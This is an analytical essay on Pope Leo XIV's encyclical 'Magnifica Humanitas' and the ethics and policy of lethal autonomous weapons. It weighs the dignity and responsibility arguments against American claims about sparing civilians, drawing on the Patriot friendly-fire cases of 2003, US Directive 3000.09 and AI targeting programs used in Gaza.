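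Catholics need not regard everything in an encyclical as infallible, but the Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that they owe a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will. This is less than the assent they owe to defined dogma. Theologians also distinguish between a moral principle and its application to facts that may change. Leo XIV makes some allowance for this in *Magnifica Humanitas* when he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. A Catholic general could therefore hardly dismiss Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines, but would be freer to doubt his forecast that autonomous weapons make war more likely. Leo also addresses "all men and women of goodwill", though governments are not obliged to follow his teaching.

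### The earlier teaching in *Antiqua et nova*

The Vatican had already said much of what Leo writes about weapons in the encyclical. Its departments for doctrine and for culture wrote *Antiqua et nova* ("Old and new"), a note on AI dated 28 January 2025. Pope Francis approved the note, but it ranks below an encyclical. *Antiqua et nova* objects to lethal autonomous weapons because they make war easier to wage and lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making." It repeats Francis's call to prohibit their use.

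They also raised a danger that Leo leaves out of his section on weapons. They noted that some AI researchers fear machines able to kill precisely are a small step from machines whose destruction could threaten whole regions or humanity itself. They took this danger seriously but considered misuse of the technology by malicious people more urgent.

*Magnifica humanitas* is the first encyclical to include the appeal against autonomous weapons, according to National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*. Leo opens the subject by writing that the digital revolution "is changing the nature of conflict", very probably the source of the position paper's headline claim. His claim is broader than the paper's, covering cyberattacks, disinformation and the automation of strategic decisions as well as weapons. He also grants that AI can help protect civilians.

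### Easier wars and "artificial moral agents"

In paragraph 197, Leo writes that autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, and that this makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. A government that sends autonomous weapons across a border instead of soldiers risks mainly money. It has fewer deaths to justify to soldiers' families and to voters, so it may give up on negotiations sooner.

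This is plausible, but it applies just as well to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Cheap autonomous weapons could also help a weak country deter a strong one, so they could either increase or reduce the number of wars overall. The only support Leo cites is *Antiqua et nova*, which says that the ease of using these weapons "militates against" the principle of war as a last resort. Leo goes further and writes that it "violates" the principle. The earlier wording is more accurate, because easier weapons make it more tempting to attack before trying other means, but a government breaks the principle only if it does so.

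In paragraph 198, Leo rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that supposedly tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. The idea has some appeal because software does not panic or take revenge, but Leo argues that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", however consistent the calculation is. He adds that AI turns defence into "threat prediction". Instead of responding to an attack, a system that predicts threats may select someone to be killed because they resemble past attackers.

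Leo concedes at the end of the paragraph that it is still worth instilling values and sound judgement in AI systems, as far as possible, and letting AI models set appropriate boundaries. This is consistent with his main rule, which forbids machines from deciding to kill but does not forbid them from refusing to. For example, if a missile breaks off its attack because its software detects a hospital's markings, the machine has prevented a killing that a person had ordered.

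### Three criteria and three requirements

Leo writes in paragraph 199 that a general appeal to ethics is not enough, and gives three criteria for judging military AI. In paragraph 200 he draws three requirements from these criteria. He does not match each requirement to a criterion, so the pairing in this table is approximate.

| Criterion | What it demands | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A traceable chain of people who answer for designing, training, authorising and using the system | Investigators can reconstruct how the system and its users reached a decision |
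| Time for moral judgement | Speed and efficiency never come first in irreversible decisions | Lethal force stays under human control |
| Protection of civilians | Attackers do not confuse civilians with combatants or ignore the effects on them | States agree on a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and vital infrastructure |

The requirement to reconstruct decisions is the most demanding of these and covers "all systems used in a war setting", including software that only advises people. For a loitering munition, investigators would need the order, the name of whoever activated it, the target profile, the software version and the sensor readings from the last seconds. Because the munition destroys itself on impact, it would have to transmit those readings beforehand, when an enemy may be jamming its radio. Even a complete log would show only a neural network's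 inputs and outputs. Leo acknowledges that the internal processes of current AI systems remain largely unknown. If "reconstructing" a decision means explaining why the software reached it, his requirement would rule out most modern image recognition for targeting.

The criterion on time is much vaguer. Leo sets no minimum time for a person to think, so an officer with ten seconds per target could claim to meet the requirement of human control. The criterion on civilians is too strict if taken literally, because no soldier or weapon can always tell combatants from civilians. It makes more sense as a duty to prevent such mistakes.

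In these paragraphs, Leo asks for the "most rigorous ethical constraints" and an international framework, but not for a treaty ban. The Holy See's diplomats turned these requests into the moratorium and partial ban they proposed in Geneva.

### What "disarming" AI means

Leo's call to disarm AI, his best-known phrase about the technology, is only partly about weapons. In paragraph 110 he explains that disarming AI means freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he also finds in business and research. Companies and states race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets to gain commercial or geopolitical dominance. Disarming AI also means rejecting the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern, and breaking monopolies so that different cultures can debate and shape the technology. Leo adds that regulation alone is not enough.

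By this definition, AI could remain "armed" even if an army scrapped all its autonomous weapons, because a few firms would still control it. Leo makes a related point about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values. He wants people to be able to debate those values openly, and objects to a small group choosing them for everyone else.

Cusimano Love (2026) welcomed this wider meaning in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, published in *Arms Control Today*, reading it as a call for citizens, AI builders and governments not to leave pivotal decisions to technology elites. However, the phrase is of limited use as a guide for arms control, because negotiators can hardly write a rule about a mentality as they can about target profiles.

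### The central argument, step by step

The core of the case is three sentences in paragraph 198, which rely on some unstated assumptions. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. A decision to kill a person requires moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. Machines have no conscience, bear no responsibility and recognise nobody as a person.
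4. People may not entrust an irreversible decision to something that lacks what the decision requires.
5. People who use an autonomous weapon entrust it with the decision to kill.

Therefore, people may not use autonomous weapons to kill.

Leo states the second and third premises and the conclusion, which he extends to all irreversible decisions. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) puts the idea more briefly in a heading of its *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), calling moral judgement in war "an exclusively human domain".

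Few people would dispute the first premise. The second depends on what "recognition" means. An artillery officer who fires at a map square doesn't see the people in it or know who they are. If moral judgement requires recognising each individual, the officer has not made one. If it only requires knowing that there are people in the square and that their lives matter, a commander launching a loitering munition can know the same about the people in its search area. Conscience raises a similar difficulty, since a terrified conscript may shoot without consulting it. But the conscript could have refused, and may later feel remorse or stand trial, so the capacity for conscience is there even when it goes unused.

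The third premise holds for the weapons armies have now. A munition that compares radio signals with a stored profile has no conscience on any sensible definition. It is less obvious that no future machine could have one, and Leo should be cautious here, given his own remark about how little anyone understands of AI's inner workings. His confidence comes from a philosophical view that ties moral understanding to having a body, living through experiences and maturing in relationships. *Antiqua et nova* says that even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely "functional". Philosophers who think that minds consist in functions will disagree. This matters little for a treaty on present-day weapons, since the case for using them does not depend on their having a conscience.

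The fourth premise is too broad. An implanted defibrillator reads a patient's heartbeat and determines within seconds whether to give a shock. It has no moral judgement, and an error can be fatal, yet cardiologists do nothing wrong by implanting it. The natural reply is that the patient agreed to the device, which is there to save their life, while people in a weapon's search area have not agreed to the weapon. The premise is much more convincing if it covers only decisions to harm someone.

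The fifth premise is the weakest. If machines only calculate, as Leo insists, they decide nothing, and whoever launched the weapon made the decision. But if the machine does decide, it begins to look like the moral agent that Leo says it cannot be.

*Antiqua et nova* offers a way around this difficulty by using Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, while human beings can also decide. So when an autonomous weapon chooses one truck over another, nobody decides that the people in the chosen truck should die. The wrong is that nobody made this decision, and the argument is stronger if it concludes that nobody may kill people unless someone has made a judgement about that killing. Leo leaves open how specific that judgement must be and how long before the strike a person can make it.

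### Is it worse to die by machine than by shell?

Critics of the dignity argument point out that an artillery shell cannot recognise a person either. They argue that someone killed by a shell in a trench is shown no more respect than someone selected by an autonomous drone. The drone at least checks for some features of a soldier before it attacks, which a landmine does not. On this view, a machine that kills a lawful target does that person no additional wrong.

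One could reply that an artillery crew chooses a place after considering who is there, while the drone selects a person by measurements of their body or equipment, and that this is what Leo means by reducing victims to data. This is partly convincing, but a sniper looking through a thermal sight also relies on shape, heat and movement. The sniper can notice something that no profile includes, such as a soldier weeping or trying to surrender, and decide not to shoot. This possibility of mercy distinguishes the sniper from the drone, though long-range gunners do not offer it either.

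Landmines only partly help the critics' case. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so comparing a weapon to a mine is a weak defence of it. But the campaign for the ban argued mainly that mines kill and maim civilians for decades after a war, rather than that they insult the dignity of soldiers.

Leo could accept much of the criticism, because he does not limit his objection to autonomous weapons. He writes in paragraph 199 that any technology for attacking "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict, which applies to artillery and high-altitude bombing too. This makes his position consistent, but it weakens the case for a ban on autonomous weapons alone. The argument is stronger as a claim about the duty of those who order killings than as a claim that victims suffer an extra injury. Commanders owe it to the people they kill to consider first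 whether those people should die, and this is harder with a weapon that searches a wide area for hours than with a shell.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument about responsibility its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose that a highly autonomous weapon, which learns from experience, bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

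- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could make such choices, and they could not predict what it would learn.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish it, since it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible and that using such weapons is therefore wrong. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are not fully responsible themselves.

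The usual answer is that commanders are responsible for the risk they take. If tests show that a munition mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles once in fifty attempts, and a commander releases it over farmland at harvest time, the commander is to blame for a farmer's death, even without having predicted which farmer would die. Designers who hid the test results, or officials who approved the weapon without reading them, would share the blame. *Antiqua et nova* similarly says that people who use AI for a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

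This leaves cases in which everyone was careful and the weapon still killed the wrong person. Soldiers' honest mistakes also cause blameless deaths, and the law does not forbid armies from using soldiers. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that what matters most is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments should regulate its design accordingly. They seem largely right about weapons with well-tested, narrow functions. Sparrow's argument holds up better for systems that change through learning in the field, because tests before deployment may reveal little about how they will behave later.

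Leo's position is milder than Sparrow's. He writes that automation increases the "risk of abdicating responsibility", and he wants the people in the chain held to account, which assumes that someone in it can be responsible. If investigators can always find the responsible people, concern about responsibility supports good records and working courts, and a ban on autonomous weapons has to rest on the argument that someone must judge each killing.

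### Weapons that already exist

The argument also applies to weapons that armies have used for decades without much moral protest. Some artillery shells release small munitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at any armoured vehicle they detect. The gunner chooses the area, but the munition selects the tank because it matches a profile, so on Leo's premises a machine has decided to kill the crew. Missile-defence guns are easier to exempt, since they mostly shoot at objects with nobody aboard.

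A defender of the encyclical could accept that such shells are wrong, which is consistent but would persuade few armies. The defender could also limit the rule to weapons that aim directly at people, but the shell would still kill the tank's crew. A better defence is that the gunner has made the judgment to kill, because the shell searches a few hundred metres for a few seconds and the gunner has good reason to think that only enemy tanks are there. On this view, the limits on area and time make the shell acceptable, and its difference from a loitering munition is one of degree. The Holy See's proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest fits this reading, but the wording of paragraph 198 makes no distinctions of degree.

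### The dispute over just war theory

Paragraph 192, five paragraphs before the section on weapons, caused a bigger argument among Catholics than anything Leo wrote about machines. Just war theory, which goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, sets conditions under which a war may be morally legitimate. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, requires among other things that the aggressor's damage be lasting, grave and certain, that all other means have failed, that there be serious prospects of success, and that fighting not cause greater evils than it removes.

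Leo writes that leaders have too often used just war theory to justify any kind of war. He calls the theory "now outdated" but upholds "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In a footnote he quotes Francis's warning that people read the right of defence so broadly that they justify even "preventive" attacks. McElwee (2026) reported for Reuters that Leo had repudiated a teaching in use since at least the fifth century.

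The theologian Tobias Winright disagreed in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026). He points out that the Catechism describes its conditions for legitimate defence as the traditional elements of just war doctrine, so anyone who keeps strict self-defence keeps most of the theory. He also quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who wrote about the Second World War that the Ten Commandments keep their force even when people violate them. This answers Leo's complaint about misuse well. In June, Leo gave reporters another reason, that the theory comes from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons. But more destructive weapons are a reason to apply the condition about greater evils more strictly, which requires keeping it.

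Another critic, the German social ethicist Manfred Spieker, thinks that Leo rejects just war theory and then brings it back indirectly, according to PCh24.pl's *Leon XIV odrzuca doktrynę wojny sprawiedliwej?* (2026). Lugo's *¿Desactualizada u obsoleta?* (2026) calls the declaration bold and remarks on the scare quotes around "just war". In an interview for Pentin's *From Augustine to Auschwitz* (2026), John Rist, a historian of early Christian thought, argues that history from the fall of Rome to the Second World War shows the need for moral clarity about war.

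Senior churchmen also differ. Kurian (2026) reports in *From aggression to response to aggression* that Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, told a meeting of cardinals in June that legitimate defence needs clarifying "in its strictest sense". Some cardinals at the meeting preferred to speak of a "right to a proportionate defense". According to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*, Fernández denied that destroying entire cities could be proportionate defence and criticised claims of "preventive" war in Gaza, Lebanon, Ukraine and elsewhere. By September, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington was welcoming the change, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*.

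Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who runs the Holy See's foreign relations, was much more reserved. InfoVaticana's *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa* (2026) reports that he told foreign correspondents in October that he was no pacifist and warned of a "dangerous pacifism" that would abandon just war theory. He wanted to reformulate it, with the many thousands of Catholic soldiers in mind. But on 19 November, the date of the position paper, InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026) reported that Cardinal Michael Czerny had told an audience in Sofia that the Pope considers the theory obsolete.

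### Does the case against autonomous weapons depend on paragraph 192?

The central argument is about who judges a killing, which matters as much in a war of self-defence as in a war of conquest. A Catholic who thinks Leo was wrong about just war theory can accept paragraph 198 in full. A strict pacifist can accept it too, but has little need of it, because they already reject all killing, whoever decides on it.

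Some of Leo's supporting arguments need parts of the theory. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, whom Winright cites, observed that Leo uses just war criteria in the encyclical. The objection that autonomous weapons make war more feasible relies on the principle of last resort, and the criterion on civilians is the traditional immunity of non-combatants. It makes more sense to read "outdated" as rejecting the theory as a licence for war while keeping its limits, because Leo would undermine his own paragraphs 197 and 199 if he meant that these principles no longer hold.

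For the diplomats in Geneva, the dispute matters less still, because the position paper leaves the theory out and appeals to humanitarian law instead.

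## The American argument that autonomous weapons can spare civilians

Read as a statement of fact, the Holy See's claim of "even more inhumane conduct" means that more civilians would die. American diplomats have argued the opposite in Geneva since April 2018. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a six-page United States working paper for the expert group, describes five ways in which autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. It concludes that governments should encourage such inventions rather than "stigmatize or ban" them. The American delegation repeated the list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) and proposed that the expert group start a catalogue of examples.

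Civilians often die in attacks because the attacker did not know they were there, mistook them for fighters, used a larger bomb than the target needed, or fired in a hurry. A machine could plausibly help with any of these problems.

### Precision and self-destruction

The best-known example in the American paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried a North Vietnamese supply line. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of newly developed laser-guided bombs destroyed it. An army that needs fewer bombs to destroy a target will usually hit fewer bystanders, because fewer bombs miss. Accurate weapons can also use smaller warheads. The paper mentions the DAGR, a missile then under development that was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.

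The bridge is poor evidence for autonomous weapons, though, because people chose it as the target. The new bombs hit it more accurately, but a laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that someone keeps on the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover such bombs, because it treats them as manually guided.

Many of the paper's other examples have the same problem:

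| Example | What the machine does | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | Finds and intercepts an aircraft with its own radar after launch | Normally the pilot |
| TrackingPoint rifle | Corrects the aim | The shooter |
| Boomerang | Locates the source of gunfire with microphones | Nobody, since it is not a weapon |
| Land-based Phalanx | Shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs | The machine |
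| CBU-105 cluster bomb | Releases submunitions that detect and attack armoured vehicles | The machine |

Only the Phalanx and the CBU-105 clearly select their own targets, and only the CBU-105 attacks objects with people inside. The American case for the CBU-105 is reasonable, though limited, because forty submunitions that each search for a tank are less dangerous to nearby farmers than hundreds that explode wherever they land.

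Self-destruction, the second mechanism, is older and much less controversial. A 1907 treaty already included the principle that naval mines should become harmless once they had served their purpose. Some anti-aircraft shells self-destruct in the air so they do not fall on the town below, and US Army engineers have worked on a heavy machine-gun bullet that breaks apart after a set distance. These devices limit harm without selecting targets, so even a supporter of a complete ban could welcome them.

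How much autonomous weapons help spare civilians depends on how reliably they work. After the Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch reported finding submunitions that had neither attacked a vehicle nor destroyed themselves, some of them near villages.

### Better information and less haste

The third and fourth mechanisms concern what commanders know before they attack. Software can search hours of drone video for people, hospitals and cultural sites that analysts would miss. It can also estimate the effects of a blast in minutes rather than the hours or days planners once needed, giving commanders time to compare warheads and angles of attack.

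In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an American officer, describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. About twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same place. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gunners to fire, and they wounded two of their own side. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision.

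That combination is consistent, because software of this kind is a decision-support system, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. Its benefits are therefore a weak argument against the Holy See's demands. The software also has a drawback, since if it can find a hospital in a video feed, it can also find more targets to bomb.

The fifth mechanism, less need to fire in haste, supports the American position better. Soldiers under attack shoot back at once, with little time to check who else is near the enemy. If a robot goes ahead of a patrol and is ambushed, nobody has to fire immediately to save a life. The land-based Phalanx can shoot down incoming mortar bombs, which gives officers time to check whether the launch site is next to a school.

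However, a remotely controlled robot offers much of the same protection, and the paper's own examples include remotely piloted aircraft. Autonomy adds most when the enemy jams the radio link or an attack comes too fast for a person to respond. Commanders must also be willing to lose the machine, which is easier with a cheap drone than with a radar worth many millions of dollars.

### Arkin's robots without fear or anger

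Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, extended the point about self-preservation in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure, because it has no life of its own to protect. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge when a comrade dies.

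Arkin supports this with a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Arkin expects robots to behave better than these soldiers did, though not perfectly.

Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", people's habit of fitting new information into the story they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter descending to attack and shot it down with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

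Arkin's proposed design includes an "ethical governor", software between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It blocks any attack that the mission orders don't call for or that violates a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war. If an attack passes this test, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it, or blocks the shot.

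Leo XIV replies to the idea of "artificial moral agents" that moral judgement is more than calculation. This does not refute Arkin's argument, which requires the robot to behave better, not to have a conscience. Two practical objections are more serious. First, a rule against attacking surrendering soldiers only helps if the robot recognises a surrender, and Arkin demonstrated the governor in simulations, where the program already had the facts it needed. Second, many atrocities follow from orders rather than rage. A frightened conscript may refuse an order to fire into a crowd, but a government can change the governor's list of prohibitions so that the robot carries it out.

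Arkin nevertheless supported a moratorium in 2013, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, while opposing a permanent ban. The Holy See also wants a moratorium, but Arkin would lift it once the machines had met the required standard, while the Holy See would keep it until a treaty was in place that banned some of them however well they performed. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, rejects bans based on today's technology because the sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians.

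### American policy in late 2026

American rules do not require a person to approve each strike. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the judgement can come entirely before launch. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) include, among the uses of autonomy, attacks on specific targets the commander did not know of when activating the weapon.

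The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it before the forces receive it. The reviewers check that tests under realistic conditions include an enemy who adapts, that the weapon stays within the intended area and time, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review.

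Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attack are exempt from the review if they target objects. Weapons that select people as targets are not exempt, but the directive does not prohibit them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. This is a sensible standard for an army, but it sets no number and does not require a machine to make fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaces, so it is less strict than Arkin's condition for lifting a moratorium.

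President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no news outlet appears to have reported a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

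Trump repeats the humanitarian argument in the memorandum, writing that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". But its main theme is speed, as was the case with the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. That strategy was headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy and two companion memos as an agenda at wartime speed. According to AFCEA's *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force*, the first of the strategy's four courses of action is to "unbind" testing and evaluation of advanced AI. That could mean more testing or fewer conditions on it, and the difference matters for a directive that relies so heavily on tests.

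The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous. The quoted mission is about numbers and cost and does not mention civilians.

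Some in Congress want firmer limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter on 12 June of the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgement.

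Some defenders of American policy consider the existing rules sufficient. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the Pentagon's directive already contains the limits the UN General Assembly has called for. But the directive binds no other country, and a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite it in 90 days. Those are two of the main reasons governments want a treaty.

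### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first question to Hegseth listed by Senator Gallego's office was how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from hitting American troops. The US Army learned in 2003 how badly a heavily automated system can fail. Its Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and missiles, and their computers classify each radar track by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an attack and a soldier fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless a soldier stops it.

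On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for that class were far too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

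The soldiers checked for a friend-or-foe signal and received none, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had limited contact with headquarters. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the soldiers had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

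In the Tornado case, people trusted a wrong classification and one of them fired the missile, so the machine did not act alone. The case also gives the American paper some support. The soldiers fired early because they thought they were about to die, and operators safely elsewhere might have waited.

The second shootdown involved less human choice. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, reconstructs it in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers switched from standby to ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired two missiles without further orders. They hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

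The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a massive missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some sixty Patriot units. The radars had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even very rare errors were likely to kill someone. The board recommended more operator control and new software, displays and training.

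John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, doubts that a supervisor alone is enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that crews need a lot of training to know when to overrule it. This is a problem for the directive, which exempts supervised defences of this type from senior review.

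The shootdowns also suggest that the sky is a harder place for autonomous weapons than is commonly thought. Ramos thinks they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. Yet Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003, even though the airspace over Iraq had assigned routes and electronic identification, and contained hardly any enemy aircraft. The crew of the *Vincennes* had disbelieved correct computer information, while the Patriot crews trusted computer information that was wrong, so it is not clear that either people or machines can be relied on to catch the other's errors.

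### Deaths per strike and deaths in total

Even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, they could kill more civilians by making attacks more frequent. In this invented example, an army switches from weapons whose targets people select to autonomous ones. The new system halves civilian deaths per strike, but it is so cheap and fast that the army strikes three times as often. Each strike destroys one target.

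| | People select targets | Machines select targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per month | 100 | 300 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 40 | 60 |
| Strikes without a human choice of target, per month | 0 | 300 |

Monthly civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike, so tripling the strikes while halving the deaths per strike raises the total by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). With deaths per strike halved, the total would stay the same at 200 strikes a month, twice the original number. At 300 strikes, the system would have to cut deaths per strike by two-thirds, to about 0.13, to keep the total unchanged.

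The United States would reply that the extra strikes shorten the war. If the war ends once the army has destroyed 1,200 targets, the old weapons need twelve months and kill 480 civilians, while the new ones need four months and kill 240. The autonomous weapons then halve the deaths, even though they kill more civilians per month. But the army may instead spend the extra strikes on less important targets, because each strike now costs so little. If the war still lasts twelve months, 720 civilians die. The new weapons save lives only if the war ends in less than eight months, which means shortening it by more than a third.

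The argument then depends on why strikes become more frequent. At the Thanh Hoa bridge, accuracy reduced the number of bombs because the army had one bridge to destroy and stopped when it fell. An army hunting individual soldiers and trucks across a whole country has no such stopping point.

Both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree, because they are concerned with different rows. The American paper is mostly about the second row. Humanitarian law also applies to each attack separately, and its rule of proportionality doesn't limit total civilian harm over a war. Leo's warning that autonomous weapons make war more feasible is about the third row, and about wars that might otherwise not have started. If "inhumane" means that nobody judged a particular killing, the fourth row matters most, and better accuracy doesn't reduce it.

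### Evidence on error rates

The United States said in 2018 that smart weapons "have been shown" to reduce risks to civilians, but gave no figures comparing the error rates of autonomous weapons with those of weapons under human direction. Good public figures of that kind are hard to find. Producing them would require comparing attacks on similar targets in similar places, with an honest count of everyone the weapons hit. Armies often do not know whom they killed, and they rarely publish test results that an enemy could use.

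The human record is certainly poor. American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot air defense system's record in 2003 looks terrible or excellent depending on what its errors are compared with. Two of its eleven engagements with missiles or aircraft destroyed allied aircraft, but it did not fire on tens of thousands of other allied flights.

Laboratory accuracy can mislead for the same reason. Suppose software classifies trucks correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a munition searches an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. It would correctly identify about 10 military trucks and mistake about 10 civilian trucks for military ones, so about half of its targets would be civilian. In a desert with only military traffic, the same software would target no civilian trucks. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging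 the risk to civilians unless the army also states where it will use the weapon.

In a 2013 American study based on classified military data on Afghanistan, Larry Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Many people had expected drones to be safer because they can watch a target for hours. People chose the targets in both cases, so the comparison does not measure the effect of autonomy. It does show that armies can make such comparisons when they want to, and that better sensors alone do not guarantee fewer civilian casualties.

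Outside assessments of American AI weapons are not reassuring. In October, a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon does not always closely follow its own guidelines in its AI projects, some of which are weapons (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" when he refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for that purpose, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*). His judgement applies to large general-purpose models, which a munition that homes in on radar signals does not need.

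## Target selection by software in Gaza

Lavender and the Gospel, the two best-known programs that Israeli forces used in Gaza, were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Lavender scored people and the Gospel proposed buildings as targets, but a person approved each attack and soldiers carried it out. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction. The moratorium that the Holy See wants would therefore not have stopped either program.

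The case still bears on the position paper's claims that AI reduces victims to data and that relying on automated assessments can weaken human judgement even under formal oversight. Most of the evidence comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in which six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war described how it worked. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham's sources include both whistleblowers and people who think the war justifies everything the army did. That makes the testimony somewhat stronger, because some of the officers who described the loosest practices were defending them.

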